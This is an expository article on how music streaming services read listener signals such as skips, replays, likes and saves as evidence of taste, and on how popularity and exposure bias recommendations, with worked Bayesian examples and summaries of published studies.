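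Brost and colleagues had found a similar pattern. People were least likely to skip a song that started because the previous one finished, and more likely to skip one they had selected themselves. This makes it harder to treat a completed play as a sign of liking. The listener who searched for song 1 clearly wanted to hear it, while song 2 came on as she cooked, yet songs that start the way song 2 did are generally more likely to be played to the end.

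Meggetto and colleagues found that the sound of a song added nothing to their predictions when the network had no information about the listener's taste. The features describe how a song sounds, and the dataset doesn't identify its users, so the network could not learn that a particular person loves jazz or is tired of a particular hit. The result therefore doesn't show that people skip regardless of what is playing.

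### How much one skip is worth

Bayes' theorem gives a way to combine these considerations. It takes the probability of something before an observation and calculates what the probability should be afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener has a 0.3 chance of disliking a song the service is about to play. If she is attentive, she skips 80% of the songs she dislikes and 35% of those she likes, for the sorts of reasons described above. When she skips this one, the chance that she dislikes it becomes

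*P(dislike | skip) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.35) = 0.24 / 0.485 ≈ 0.49*

Even after the skip, the listener is slightly more likely to like the song than to dislike it. She skips disliked songs at more than twice the rate of liked ones, but the service plays her so many more songs she likes than dislikes that liked songs still account for about half of her skips.

Now suppose she is inattentive and skips only 5% of the songs she dislikes and 2% of those she likes. A completed play is then almost no evidence that she likes the song, because she lets nearly every song play. Her rare skips are still about as informative as an attentive listener's.

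| Listener | Chance of dislike after a skip | Chance of liking after a completed play |
|---|---|---|
| Before either event | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Attentive | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Inattentive | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Equally likely to be either | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The last row is closest to the service's position, since the service usually can't tell whether anyone is listening closely. A system that weighted every completed play as if the listener were attentive would greatly overstate the evidence from background music.

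More observations help if they are independent. A second skip of the same song by the attentive listener would raise the chance of dislike to about 0.69, and a third to about 0.84. But two skips on the same evening may have a single cause, such as her mood, in which case the second adds little evidence of dislike.

### Skips and thumbs on Pandora

Pandora's radio stations collect both skips and thumbs-down, so researchers can compare the two. Mei and colleagues used training data with 13 skips and four thumbs-up for every thumbs-down. They wanted to improve a sequence model that predicts which song a listener will give a thumbs-up. Such a model needs negative examples to compare with the liked song, and engineers often pick these at random. Random songs make the task too easy because most belong to an unrelated genre.

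The researchers replaced them with songs the listener had rejected. For each liked song, they looked first for a thumbs-down on the same station that day, then for a skip on the same station that day. If they found neither, they used a later thumbs-down or skip, and if there was none, a random song. They tested the model on pairs of songs from the following month, one with a thumbs-up and one with a thumbs-down from the same listener on the same station. The model had to score the liked song higher, so guessing would succeed half the time.

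Using negative feedback improved accuracy by 6%. Almost all of the gain came from the real negative examples, and little came from adding skips and thumbs-down to the listening history given to the model. Stoikov and Wen had found a similar result on Piki with matrix factorisation. Users liked 50.1% of the recommended songs when the model was trained on likes and treated unrated songs as dislikes, and 59.6% when it was trained on likes and real dislikes.

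The Pandora model also learned an embedding for each kind of feedback. The embedding for a skip had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to the one for a thumbs-down and only 0.16 to the one for a thumbs-up, so on average the model treats a skip in someone's history much like a thumbs-down. This agrees with the Bayesian example, in which a skip makes dislike more likely but not certain. But training may have brought the two embeddings closer together, because it used both skips and thumbs-down as negative examples. The absolute values are also hard to interpret, since the embeddings for likes and dislikes in the Piki data had a similarity of 0.39 even though the two ratings are opposites.

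Skips are especially useful for people who give no other feedback. About 32% of the Pandora users had skipped songs but never given a thumbs-up, so a model that accepted only thumbs-up could not personalise their stations. Accepting skips increased the number of users the model could cover by 50%. Its accuracy was about 2% lower for users with almost no positive feedback.

In a later week-long test on 8 million Pandora users, Mei and colleagues compared a model trained with real negative examples to a system that did not use individual negative feedback. They report that the model raised the thumbs-up rate by 2.4% and completed plays by 0.8%. It learned from skips and thumbs-down together, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from skips.

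## What replays, saves and playlist adds say

A listener who plays a song twenty times probably likes it more than someone who plays it once. The formula c = 1 + αr, which raises a recommender's confidence as the number of plays, r, increases, depends on that assumption. But repetition also changes how people feel about music. They may need several hearings before they enjoy a song, and they may tire of it after many more. Likes, saves and playlist additions are less ambiguous because the listener has to act rather than just let the music run, but they are much less frequent than plays and people make them for various reasons.

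### Familiarity and boredom

Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that repeated exposure alone is enough to make people like something more, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. He gave 100 students 154 pairs of opposites, such as "better" and "worse", and asked which word in each pair had the more favourable meaning. In all but 28 pairs, the word most students chose was also the more common one in print. This correlation doesn't show whether exposure causes liking, because people may write more about things they already like. Zajonc therefore also cited experiments in which researchers controlled how often people saw nonsense words and symbols. Play counts raise the same problem as the word pairs, since listeners choose how often to repeat a song.

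In 1970 the psychologist Daniel Berlyne used two opposing processes to explain why liking rises and then falls with repeated exposure. People grow more comfortable with something as it becomes familiar, but they also grow bored with it. If comfort matters more at first and boredom more later, liking follows an inverted U.

Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner, in *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure*, tested how repetition affects liking. They played 40 students 15-second excerpts of orchestral music two, eight or 32 times in one session. Half the students listened closely because they had to name the lead instrument, while the others heard the music quietly in one ear and followed a story in the other. All then rated these and some new excerpts from 1 to 7. Close listeners gave their highest ratings to excerpts heard eight times, and rated those heard 32 times no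 higher than new ones. Background listeners' ratings were still rising at 32 hearings. In another experiment, using simple piano sequences, background listeners preferred the sequences they had heard most often even though they couldn't recognise them. Someone who plays a song while cooking may therefore come to like it more without noticing.

*Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity* (Madison and Schiölde, 2017) reports no peak in liking. Fifteen adults played 40 unfamiliar instrumental excerpts once a day for about four weeks. Most listened while doing something else, such as housework or driving. Their average liking rose steadily over 28 hearings, for simple and complex music alike. Four people showed slight declines, none statistically significant. Madison and Schiölde argue that earlier experiments produced boredom by repeating short or artificial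 pieces within a single session. Their own sample was small, and the participants were unusually interested in music.

Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022), in *Discovery Dynamics*, summarise two reviews of this research. One found that 50 of 57 studies of musical preference fitted an inverted U or part of one. That standard is lenient because a steady rise like Madison and Schiölde's would count as the left half of the curve. The other review fitted 268 curves from many kinds of experiment and found an inverted U overall, but the opposite shape for sounds. The experiments show that repetition can change how much people like music, but their results differ on when, or whether, liking peaks.

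### Deezer's studies of repetition

Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin work at Deezer, where they looked for the inverted U in listening logs. They had no ratings, so they measured interest by how often people let a song play for at least 30 seconds when it came on. For the 2022 study they followed seven albums during the two months after their release, when few listeners could have known the songs already. They kept the 125,000 people who had encountered at least one of the songs 40 times. The curve they fitted was

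*P(listen) = Φ(0.7952 + 0.0048x − 0.0002x²)*

Here x is the number of times the person has encountered the song, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. The curve peaks at 12 encounters but is very shallow. With these coefficients, the chance of listening is 78.9% at the second encounter, 79.5% at the twelfth and 74.8% at the fortieth. Sguerra and colleagues note that the formula doesn't fully capture the data.

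For comparison, the study also included 30 classic rock albums that many listeners would have known for years. Interest in these only declined, which supports the idea that growing familiarity causes the initial rise in interest in new songs. Listeners aged 21 or under were less interested in the new songs at first than older listeners, but their interest rose further and then fell faster. Everyone in the main sample had encountered a new song 40 times in two months, so most were probably fans of the artist.

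*Ex2Vec* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2023) included less devoted listeners. It divided pairs of listener and song into four groups by total encounters, from 5–16 to 39–50, and counted an encounter as a listen only if the person heard more than 80% of the song. At the first encounter, people in every group listened about 62% of the time. Interest then fell in the group with the fewest encounters. In the other three it rose before falling, and it rose highest in the group with the most encounters. High play counts therefore identify people who took to a song. This is partly a result of the grouping, because people whose interest grew were more likely to end up in a group with many encounters.

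The same paper presents a model that predicts whether a person will listen the next time a song comes on. It gives each listener and each song an embedding and treats the distance between the two as a lack of familiarity. Every play reduces the distance, but the reduction fades with time, as memories do. Predicted interest is highest at a middle distance, so a song that starts far from the listener may need several plays to get there. Further plays only make a song that starts very close too familiar. The model scored 64.3% on an accuracy measure where guessing scores 50%. Assuming that people would do what they did last time scored 59.9%.

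In 2025 Sguerra and colleagues tested the link between play counts and interest on a broader sample of about 11 million interactions between 40,600 users and 12,500 songs. For each number of earlier plays, they recorded whether people listened for at least 30 seconds or skipped when the song next came on. They estimated the chance of listening with a Beta distribution, which shows how plausible each possible value of an unknown probability is. A Beta(a, b) distribution has a mean of a/(a + b). They started with Beta(5, 5), equivalent to having already seen five listens and five skips, then added the observed listens to the first number and the observed skips to the second.

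Suppose that, of 40 people who had each played a song ten times, 30 listened the next time and ten skipped. The result is Beta(35, 15), with a mean of 35/50 = 0.70. The raw proportion is 0.75, but the starting assumption pulls the estimate towards 0.5. The estimate is also uncertain, with 95% of the probability between roughly 0.57 and 0.82. With 3,000 listens and 1,000 skips, the mean would be almost exactly 0.75 and the range only about 0.74 to 0.76.

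The chance of listening rose with the number of earlier plays, peaked at around ten and then fell. It was also especially high when people replayed a song straight away, and it peaked again about 24 hours after the last play.

These curves probably understate boredom, because someone tired of a song may stop playing it, which leaves no skip in the log. They are also averages, and a devoted fan may enjoy the fiftieth play as much as the tenth. The researchers removed the 1% of cases in which a person had played a song more than 57 times. Streaming logs also don't show how often someone has heard a song in total. *Familiarizing with Music* (2025), another study of Deezer users, notes that people may know a song from the radio.

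Play counts of ten or more are also fairly unusual. Hanna (2017), in *Considering Durations and Replays to Improve Music Recommender Systems*, analysed a month of logs from an international streaming platform, covering about 85 million listener-song pairs. The listener had started the song at least twice in 34% of these pairs, but ten or more times in only 2.5%. Most play counts over a single month are therefore too low for the decline after ten to matter.

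### Using the curve to weight plays

Sguerra and colleagues then used their estimates to weight plays in matrix factorisation. With raw counts, every play adds 1 to a song's weight. In their simplest alternative, a play adds the estimated chance of listening for that number of earlier plays and that time gap. If the chances for three plays were 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, the song's weight would be 2.0 instead of 3. Another version divides each chance by a term that grows with its uncertainty, so plays count for more when the estimate is more certain. Both versions keep the usual assumption that further plays add weight, but change how much each one adds.

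To test the weights, they hid two songs that each user first played later and checked how many appeared in the model's top ten recommendations. On the Deezer data, the model found 2.385% of the hidden songs with raw counts and 2.467% with the best of the new weights, a relative improvement of 3.4%, or about eight more songs in every 10,000. On data from the music website Last.fm, the share rose from 3.304% to 3.51%, a relative improvement of 6.2%. The older logarithmic formula already found 3.434% there, so much of that gain did not require the new method. The version that did best on Deezer did worse than the logarithmic formula on Last.fm.

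The gains were small partly because most people in both datasets had played most songs only once, and the method can learn little from a single play. The test also measured whether people went on to play the hidden songs, not whether they liked them.

### Why people replay a song

Some people never seem to tire of a song. For *Extreme re-listening*, Frederick Conrad of the University of Michigan and his colleagues surveyed 204 people about the song they were "listening to most often these days". Fradera (2018), in *Psychologists have explored why we sometimes like listening to the same song*, reports that they had played bittersweet songs 790 times on average, calm songs 515 times and happy songs 175 times. These counts are far higher than those at which interest peaked on Deezer. The survey asked only about each person's most-played song, so it doesn't show how common such heavy replaying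 is. Only 6% of the songs were on the radio at the time, and Fradera suggests that people get bored less easily with a song they seek out themselves.

Play counts can also mislead when compared across different kinds of music. People had played the happy songs less than a quarter as often as the bittersweet ones, although each was the song somebody was currently playing most often. A recommender that treated play counts as a direct measure of liking would rank a favourite happy song far below a favourite bittersweet one.

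People also replay music because it is useful. Sanfilippo, Spiro and colleagues (2020), in *Do the shuffle*, asked participants to shuffle their own music libraries and answer questions about the first two tracks that came up. Seventy people ranked their reasons for usually listening to those tracks. The top reason was really liking the track in 20% of cases, helping with an activity in 13.6% and bringing out an emotion or mood in 9.3%. One participant liked calm solo piano music for reading or falling asleep. Someone who plays the same quiet album every night can accumulate hundreds of plays a year, many of them while asleep. She values the album as a sleep aid but may never want to hear it during the day.

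Sguerra and colleagues acknowledge that Christmas songs and background music for work or study may have their own patterns of repetition, but their average curve doesn't separate these out. If someone plays a carol every December, for example, the eleven-month gap isn't a sign of boredom.

Hurwitz and Krumhansl's *Shifting Listening Niches* (2021) uses "listening niche" to mean the circumstances in which people hear music, including where, when and with whom. A streaming log usually shows the time and the device but not who else is in the room, so a parent who replays a nursery song for a child looks like a fan of it. When housemates share an account or a smart speaker, the service combines their tastes and may recommend music that suits neither of them.

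Habit can also keep a play count rising after enthusiasm has faded. Someone may put on the same album every morning because it is easier than choosing another. Playlists have a similar effect. The listener from the earlier example added song 1 to her running playlist, so it comes on whenever she runs. Each of those plays counts as organic, though she chose to add the song only once. Her twentieth play on a run is therefore much weaker evidence that she values the song than her twentieth search for it would be.

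### Likes, saves and playlist additions

A completed play requires no action from the listener, but a like, a save or a playlist addition does. People rarely bother to save a song they dislike, so the act is strong evidence of liking even though most liked songs never receive it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 0.7 chance that a listener likes a particular song. If she saves one in ten of the songs she likes and one in 200 of those she dislikes, then

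*P(like | save) = (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.005) ≈ 0.98*

If she doesn't save the song, the chance that she likes it falls only to about 0.68, so a service that treated every unsaved song as unwanted would be wrong about most of them.

The best available comparison of saves with people's opinions comes from Sanfilippo and colleagues. Their 397 participants shuffled their libraries, rated the tracks that came up, and enjoyed 91% of them. They were neutral about most of the rest and disliked only 21 of 784 tracks. This doesn't show that people like 91% of tracks when they save them, because some participants may already have deleted music they no longer liked, and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and social media. Still, 91% is much higher than anyone could expect from completed plays, which include tracks autoplayed while the listener was busy.

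Likes are rare in *Yambda-5B*, the Yandex dataset, with one for every 52 listens. The share of songs that get a like is higher than this suggests, because a person can play a song many times but needs to like it only once. Stoikov and Wen observe that when rating is voluntary, people mostly rate things they feel strongly about, and rate more of what they like than of what they dislike. Likes outnumber dislikes by nearly eight to one on Yandex, but most ratings on Stoikov and Wen's own app, where users had to rate every clip, were dislikes. The music also differed, but the contrast suggests that voluntary ratings capture only a small part of what users dislike.

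People also withdraw their likes. The Yandex data contain 33 million of these "unlikes", or 37 for every 100 new likes. Some cancel likes from before the 11-month period the dataset covers, so the ratio doesn't mean that people regretted 37% of their likes. Only 5% of unlikes happened during recommended listening, compared with 42% of likes. Perhaps people discover songs through recommendations but withdraw their likes while tidying their collections. If so, many likes will remain long after the listener has lost interest in the song. One of Sanfilippo's participants had loved a track when she got it but was now "over it" and wanted to skip it. In the past month, only about two-thirds of the participants had heard the track they wrote about.

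Even when they are up to date, these acts can express things other than enjoyment of a song:

- **Filing.** People save songs so that they can find them again, and they often save whole albums. Liking the artist was the most common reason that Sanfilippo's participants gave for downloading a track, slightly ahead of liking how it sounded. A person who saves an album for three of its songs also saves the other nine.
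- **An occasion or mood.** Sanfilippo and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made playlists for specific situations, and the situation strongly influenced what they chose. One of their own participants called a track good but was "never in the mood for it". Someone planning a party may add songs for her guests that she wouldn't play for herself.
- **Self-presentation.** Hanna points out that other users can often see explicit ratings, and that people don't always want to share their tastes. A listener may therefore play a song in private without ever pressing "like". Some people may also like songs because they want others to see them doing so.
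- **An intention.** Some participants had downloaded music because they enjoyed the artist's earlier work. A save of this kind is a prediction that the person will like the song, and she may never come back to find out.

A playlist addition often shows more than a like does, because the playlist's name and other songs can show what the person wants the song for. If someone adds a song to a running playlist, that helps a service find music for her runs, but it is less clear that she would enjoy the song at other times. Playlists are also an important way of listening. In the same survey, 37% of the 322 respondents said they usually chose music through their own playlists, and 45% said they usually picked individual tracks.

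Later behaviour can resolve some of this ambiguity. If a listener saves a song and searches for it several times over the following months, she probably wasn't just filing it. If she never plays it again, she may have saved it intending to come back to it.

### Ranking the signals

The table ranks the signals from strongest to weakest as evidence about whether a particular listener likes a particular song. The order is a judgement, because none of these studies compared all the signals on the same listeners.

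| Signal | What it suggests | How often a service has it |
|---|---|---|
| Like or save, then repeated searches over later weeks | She likes the song and still did recently | Rarely, and only after a delay |
| Like | She liked it when she pressed the button | One for every 52 listens on Yandex |
| Save or playlist addition | She liked it, or wanted it for an occasion or for later | The public Spotify and Yandex data don't count these |
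| Repeated searches on different days | Someone using the account wants to hear it | Less often than replays in general |
| Replays from a playlist or autoplay | She tolerates it and may like it | Often: in a month, people started about a third of their songs more than once, by any route |
| Skip | She may dislike it, or not want it now | About half of plays |
| One completed play | She didn't mind it enough to change it, if she was listening | About half of plays |

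A skip is stronger evidence of what listeners value than a completed play, because inattentive listeners let almost everything play but rarely skip.

Weak signals can add up to stronger evidence when they are frequent. With the invented numbers from that example and the one on saves, about nine completed plays would provide as much evidence of liking as one save if the plays were independent, but repeat plays from the same playlist are not.

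## Why popular songs look better liked than they are

A listener can play, skip or save a song only if she comes across it. Exposure means whether, and how often, anyone offers her the song, for example through a recommendation or a chart. The size of a song's audience therefore depends on two things:

*listeners who play it = listeners exposed to it × share of those listeners who play it*

Only the share of people who engage with a song after coming across it is evidence of liking. Exposure is a confounder because it can make two songs seem to differ in appeal when they really differ in how many people have come across them.

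Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to favour already popular songs beyond what a listener's own taste warrants. Recommending hits isn't biased in itself. A page of hits suits someone who mostly loves hits, but it is biased for someone whose favourite songs are mostly obscure. Many common measures ignore this difference, as Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, point out. The table follows their classification:

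| Measure | What it shows | Uses the listener's own history? |
|---|---|---|
| Average popularity | How popular the recommended songs are | No |
| Coverage | What share of the catalogue the service recommends to anyone | No |
| Gini coefficient | How unequally recommendations are spread over songs | No |
| Popularity lift | How much more popular the recommendations are than the songs in her history | Yes |

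If the songs in a listener's history average 2,000 plays and her recommendations average 3,000, the popularity lift is (3,000 − 2,000)/2,000 = 0.5. This measure comes closest to the definition above, but it relies on her history reflecting her taste. If she has only come across hits, her history will be full of hits, and a recommender that keeps offering them will get a perfect score of zero.

### How exposure gets into the model

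Hu and colleagues' version of matrix factorisation treats every unplayed song as weak evidence of dislike. Suppose a service has 10,000 listeners and 30 of them have played a certain song once. If α, the weight added for each play, is 40, those 30 listeners have a combined weight of 30 × 41 = 1,230, against 9,970 for the listeners who haven't played it. For a song that 1,000 people have played once, the weights are 41,000 and 9,000. The algorithm reduces its loss by predicting that nearly everyone has little interest in the first song, even if most of them have never seen it.

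Songs with few plays also get unreliable embeddings. If only one person has played a song, the algorithm can place it only by that person's other music, however varied that is. *Exploring Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation Models and Commercial Steaming Services* (2022) uses a sample of 3,000 people from Last.fm, a website that logs its users' listening, and about two-thirds of the 352,805 artists in the sample appear in only one person's history. When the researchers hid part of the data for testing, the rest no longer included nearly 48,000 of the artists, so a model that learns only from plays could learn nothing about them.

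A high play count can also come from a small group of devoted fans. In the Last.fm data behind *Project Qualia* (2026), the Korean group BTS and related acts account for 5.7% of all listening, mostly because of 356 heavy listeners who make up 3.8% of the sample. That is enough to affect how the model arranges the songs around them.

### Correcting for exposure

Raw play counts can mislead because they depend on how many listeners are offered a song. In an invented example, a service offers song A to all 10,000 of its listeners, and 10% play it. It offers song B to 100 listeners chosen at random, and 30% play it. Song A is played by 1,000 people and song B by only 30, even though listeners who were offered song B were three times as likely to play it.

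| | Song A | Song B |
|---|---|---|
| Plays | 1,000 | 30 |
| Chance that a listener was offered it | 1 | 0.01 |
| Plays divided by that chance | 1,000 | 3,000 |

A leads by 1,000 to 30 in the raw counts. Dividing each count by the song's chance of exposure estimates how many people would have played it if the service had offered both songs to everyone. By that estimate, B leads by three to one. The estimate for B is less certain because it rests on 100 people. Its standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so the true share of people who would play B probably lies between 21% and 39%, which would still put B ahead. But if the service had offered B to ten people and three had played it, the standard error would be 14.5 points, and B might be no better liked than A.

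This correction is called inverse propensity weighting, where the propensity is the chance of exposure. When engineers train a recommender with it, they divide the loss for each pair of listener and song by that chance, so each play of B counts 100 times as much as a play of A.

The method works only if the service knows each listener's chance of seeing the song, including how that chance varies with taste. If it had picked the 100 listeners because they love B's genre, their 30% would be weak evidence about everyone else. Weighting also can't account for people who had no chance of seeing the song, because there are no observations of them to weight. Very small chances can magnify errors. If a song had a one in 1,000 chance of reaching a listener, a single accidental play counts as 1,000.

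Researchers who use public datasets usually don't know the chances, so they often use popularity instead. In *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, Liu, Weis and colleagues (2026) explain that a common choice is to divide by the square root of an item's popularity. In the example, A would score 1,000/√1,000 ≈ 31.6 and B 30/√30 ≈ 5.5. A's score would still be about 6 times B's, down from 33 times. Dividing by popularity itself would give every song a score of 1. A formula based on play counts alone can't distinguish a song that few people have come across from one that many people have seen and ignored.

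Even this rough substitute can help. Liu and colleagues tested it on records of places visited, businesses reviewed and books reviewed, though not on music. They hid some of each user's items and measured the share that the model ranked in its top 20. With matrix factorisation, the weighting raised that share from 9.8% to 12.0% for places and from 2.8% to 3.5% for businesses, but barely changed it for books. The weighting made little difference with a more powerful model. Cruder methods reduced accuracy. Penalising the model whenever its scores rose with popularity cut the share for places to 3.2%, and re-ranking the results in favour of less popular items lowered accuracy by about 10% on average.

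Liu and colleagues also propose giving extra weight to active users with unusual tastes. These users make up about a quarter of the total but supply around 40% of the data, and adding their data to a model's training improved recommendations for other users too. Combined with the popularity weighting, this raised the share of hidden items the models found by 20.1% on average with matrix factorisation and 1.2% with the more powerful model. But people came across the hidden items under the same unequal exposure, so the tests favour popular items and can't measure how much people would have liked items they never came across.

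### The MusicLab experiment

Ordinary listening data can't show how a song would have fared with different early exposure, because each song has only one history. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got round this by running the same small music market several times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website popular with American teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by little-known bands. A student radio DJ and a music editor recognised none of the bands or songs on the list.

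Participants chose songs to hear from a menu of band names and song titles. They rated each song from one to five stars while it played, then decided whether to download it for free. In each of two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, which saw only the names and titles. They randomly divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where the menu also showed how many earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, and participants didn't know that other worlds existed.

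The first experiment showed the songs in a grid, in a different random order for each participant. The second used a single column, and in the eight worlds the most downloaded song came first. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, and Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, give the main results:

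| | Experiment 1: random grid | Experiment 2: ranked list |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of trying the most downloaded song | About 20% | Almost 50% |
| Chance of trying a song of middling popularity | About 7% | About 5% |
| Inequality of downloads in the eight worlds (Gini) | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Inequality in the independent group (Gini) | About 0.25 | About 0.20 |
| Average gap in a song's share of downloads between two worlds | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |
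| The same gap between random halves of the independent group | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |

The Gini coefficient is 0 if every song has the same number of downloads and approaches 1 if a single song has nearly all of them. Visible download counts made success more unequal in all eight worlds of both experiments. They also made it less predictable. The average song had about 2% of all downloads, so the typical gap of 1.3 points between a song's shares in two worlds was more than half the average share. The participants and songs were alike in every world, so this difference came from who happened to arrive early and what they downloaded.

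Luck only partly determined a song's success. Songs that the independent group liked most seldom flopped in the worlds, and those it liked least seldom became hits. Songs in between could finish almost anywhere, depending on the world. When Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over the eight worlds, the averages from the two experiments agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.93. Play counts are therefore evidence of appeal, but a streaming service has data from only one world, so it can't average out the effects of chance.

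Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with 2,930 participants who were older and came from more countries. Visible counts again increased inequality, although success varied less between worlds than before. The researchers suggest this was because each new participant tried about twice as many songs, so fewer good songs went unheard.

Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the first two experiments, treating each download as the result of two decisions, which song to try and whether to download it after hearing it. In their model, download counts and the song's position on the screen affect only the first decision. The model reproduced the results well, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.52 for the second experiment, compared with the observed 0.51. If the model is right, a song's popularity affected whether people listened to it but not their opinion of it once they had.

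However, the evidence for this is indirect. In the third experiment, which Krumme and colleagues didn't analyse, participants downloaded 19.3% of the songs they tried when they could see the counts and 14.3% when they couldn't. This may be because better songs rose to the top of the list, or because the counts also influenced the decision to download.

Krumme and colleagues also ran their model of the second experiment for 100,000 listens instead of 2,500. The differences between worlds almost vanished without visible counts, but about two-thirds of the original difference remained with them. Collecting more plays therefore doesn't remove an error caused by unequal exposure.

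*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment that tested the effect of false counts. In a market with 12,207 participants, the researchers inverted the songs' popularity, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular and vice versa. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

MusicLab was much simpler than a streaming service. It had 48 songs, participants could take part only once, and half of them tried at most one song. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where songs also get advertising and press coverage.

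### Which listeners and artists lose out

*The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation* (Kowald, Schedl and Lex, 2019) compared recommendations for three groups of 1,000 Last.fm users: those whose listening overlapped least with everyone else's, those near the middle and those whose listening overlapped most. It used four algorithms to predict how much each person would play particular artists, on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

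All four algorithms made their largest errors for listeners with niche tastes. The most accurate was off by an average of 38.5 points for the niche group, 30.6 for the middle group and 37.3 for the mainstream group. The errors were significantly larger for niche listeners, but the gap between them and mainstream listeners was small. The middle group probably had the smallest errors because its members had listened to about 715 artists each, compared with around 500 in the other groups. The amount of data about a person may therefore have mattered more than how unusual her taste was. The algorithms also did not consistently exaggerate popularity more for niche listeners than for the others.

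Popularity bias may also affect women, both as listeners and as artists. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports a study in which all but one of the personalised algorithms tested intensified popularity bias for female listeners. *Tracing Affordance and Item Adoption on Music Streaming Platforms* (Shakespeare and Roth, 2021) summarises a study of Spotify by Epps-Darling and colleagues, which found that the music users chose for themselves leaned slightly more towards male artists than the music Spotify recommended. On this evidence, the recommender did not create the imbalance.

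The recommender could still help preserve the imbalance, because it favoured men almost as much as the listeners did. Schirmer and colleagues argue that recommenders biased towards popularity reinforce the under-representation of women. Users' own choices don't show that they like men's music better, because those choices also depend on exposure. In Shakespeare and Roth's Deezer data, even the users who relied least on recommendations later sought out at least a quarter of the songs that an algorithm had first played them.

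Listeners may leave a service that treats them badly. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, August 2026) analysed about 410 million interactions on a large commercial music platform. Users were called niche-heavy if at least 70% of their interactions were with less popular items, and popular-heavy if at least 70% were with popular ones. Close to half of the niche-heavy users left, compared with a quarter of the popular-heavy users, where leaving meant doing nothing on the service for 30 days in a row.

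The researchers explain this with a mathematical model in which a recommender serves a popular group and a niche group. Users return more often when it identifies their group correctly. Because the recommender learns from whoever uses it, it can become steadily better at serving one group and worse at serving the other. If the popular group exceeds a certain share of users, the niche group disappears. In one simulation, that threshold was 35%. The niche users left when the popular group made up half of all users, but both groups stayed when it made up a quarter.

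When fitted to the platform's data, the model predicts that niche users will leave. This is only weak evidence that bad recommendations drive them away, because the model already assumes that effect. They might also leave because the catalogue lacks their music or because they use several services. Whatever the reason, once they leave, a larger share of plays comes from people who like popular songs. This makes popular songs look even more widely liked in the data the service uses to train its next recommendation model.

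### Matching each listener's appetite for hits

One response is to recommend fewer hits to everyone. In April 2026, Schirmer and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon Music, proposed SPREE, a method that instead adjusts the popularity of recommendations to each user.

The researchers first measure how much the popularity of a listener's recommendations differs from that of the songs she usually plays. Suppose half of the songs recommended to her have fewer than 5,000 plays. If the recommendations match her habits, about half of the songs in her history should also have fewer than 5,000. If 80% of the songs in her history do, her recommendations are too popular, by 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If only 40% do, they are too obscure, by 0.1. To measure the overall mismatch, the researchers repeat the comparison at several points in the distribution, square the differences and average them.

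SPREE then adjusts a sequence model without retraining it. The researchers give the model some artificial histories containing only popular items and others containing only unpopular ones. The average difference between the model's internal numbers for the two sets gives a direction that corresponds to popularity. For each real user, a small additional model estimates how far off the recommendations are, and SPREE shifts the internal numbers along the popularity direction by a corresponding amount, towards popular items for some users and away from them for others.

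The researchers tested SPREE with SASRec on two sets of film ratings, one of beer reviews and one of places visited in Tokyo, but not on music. They used the strongest adjustment that reduced the model's accuracy by no more than 10%, and the mismatch fell by 4% to 16%. Shifting everyone away from popular items by the same amount more than doubled the mismatch on two of the datasets. On three of the four, SASRec's recommendations were already slightly too obscure for the average user, so making them more obscure didn't help.

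The gains are modest, and SPREE has the same weakness as popularity lift. It uses a person's history to measure how much she likes popular items, but that history also reflects what she had the chance to find. SPREE would keep recommending hits to someone who would love obscure folk music but has only come across hits.

### Popularity as a first guess

A streaming service has almost no data on a new listener, so there is a good case for starting her with popular songs. In Hu and colleagues' television data, popularity alone predicted what people would watch far better than chance. Kowald and colleagues found that Last.fm users who had listened to fewer artists tended to listen to more popular ones. Those users weren't necessarily new, but the pattern suggests that hits suit many people with short listening histories.

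Information about popularity can also help recommend new songs. *Leveraging Artist Catalogs for Cold-Start Music Recommendation* (2026) describes a model that estimates a new song's appeal from its content and the artist's earlier work. Predicting which songs would become popular made the model's recommendations more accurate. The most popular fifth of artists benefited slightly more than the rest, but less popular artists did about as well as under other methods.

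A service also has reason to be cautious about rarely offered songs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of listeners play a typical song when a service offers it. The service could start every song at Beta(2, 18), as if it had already seen two plays in 20 offers. A song that one of two people played would then have an estimate of 3/22, or about 14%, despite its raw rate of 50%. Song B from the earlier example, with 30 plays from 100 offers, would have an estimate of 32/120, or about 27%, and song A would stay at 10%. A cautious service should therefore still offer a new listener B before A. The argument for recommending popular songs supports recommending songs that a large share of people play when offered them, and a high play count is only a rough guide to which songs those are.

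People can also value a song partly because it is popular. Salganik and Watts point out that listening to the same music as others gives people something in common. For example, a listener has a good reason to choose a hit she can talk about with her friends over an equally pleasant song that none of them know.

Popularity helps listeners choose what to try, but the more they rely on it, the less the resulting counts reflect what they would have liked on their own. A service can recover some of that information by offering a few songs at random and recording each song's chance of being offered, though listeners will then hear more songs they don't like.

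## How recommendations change listening and taste

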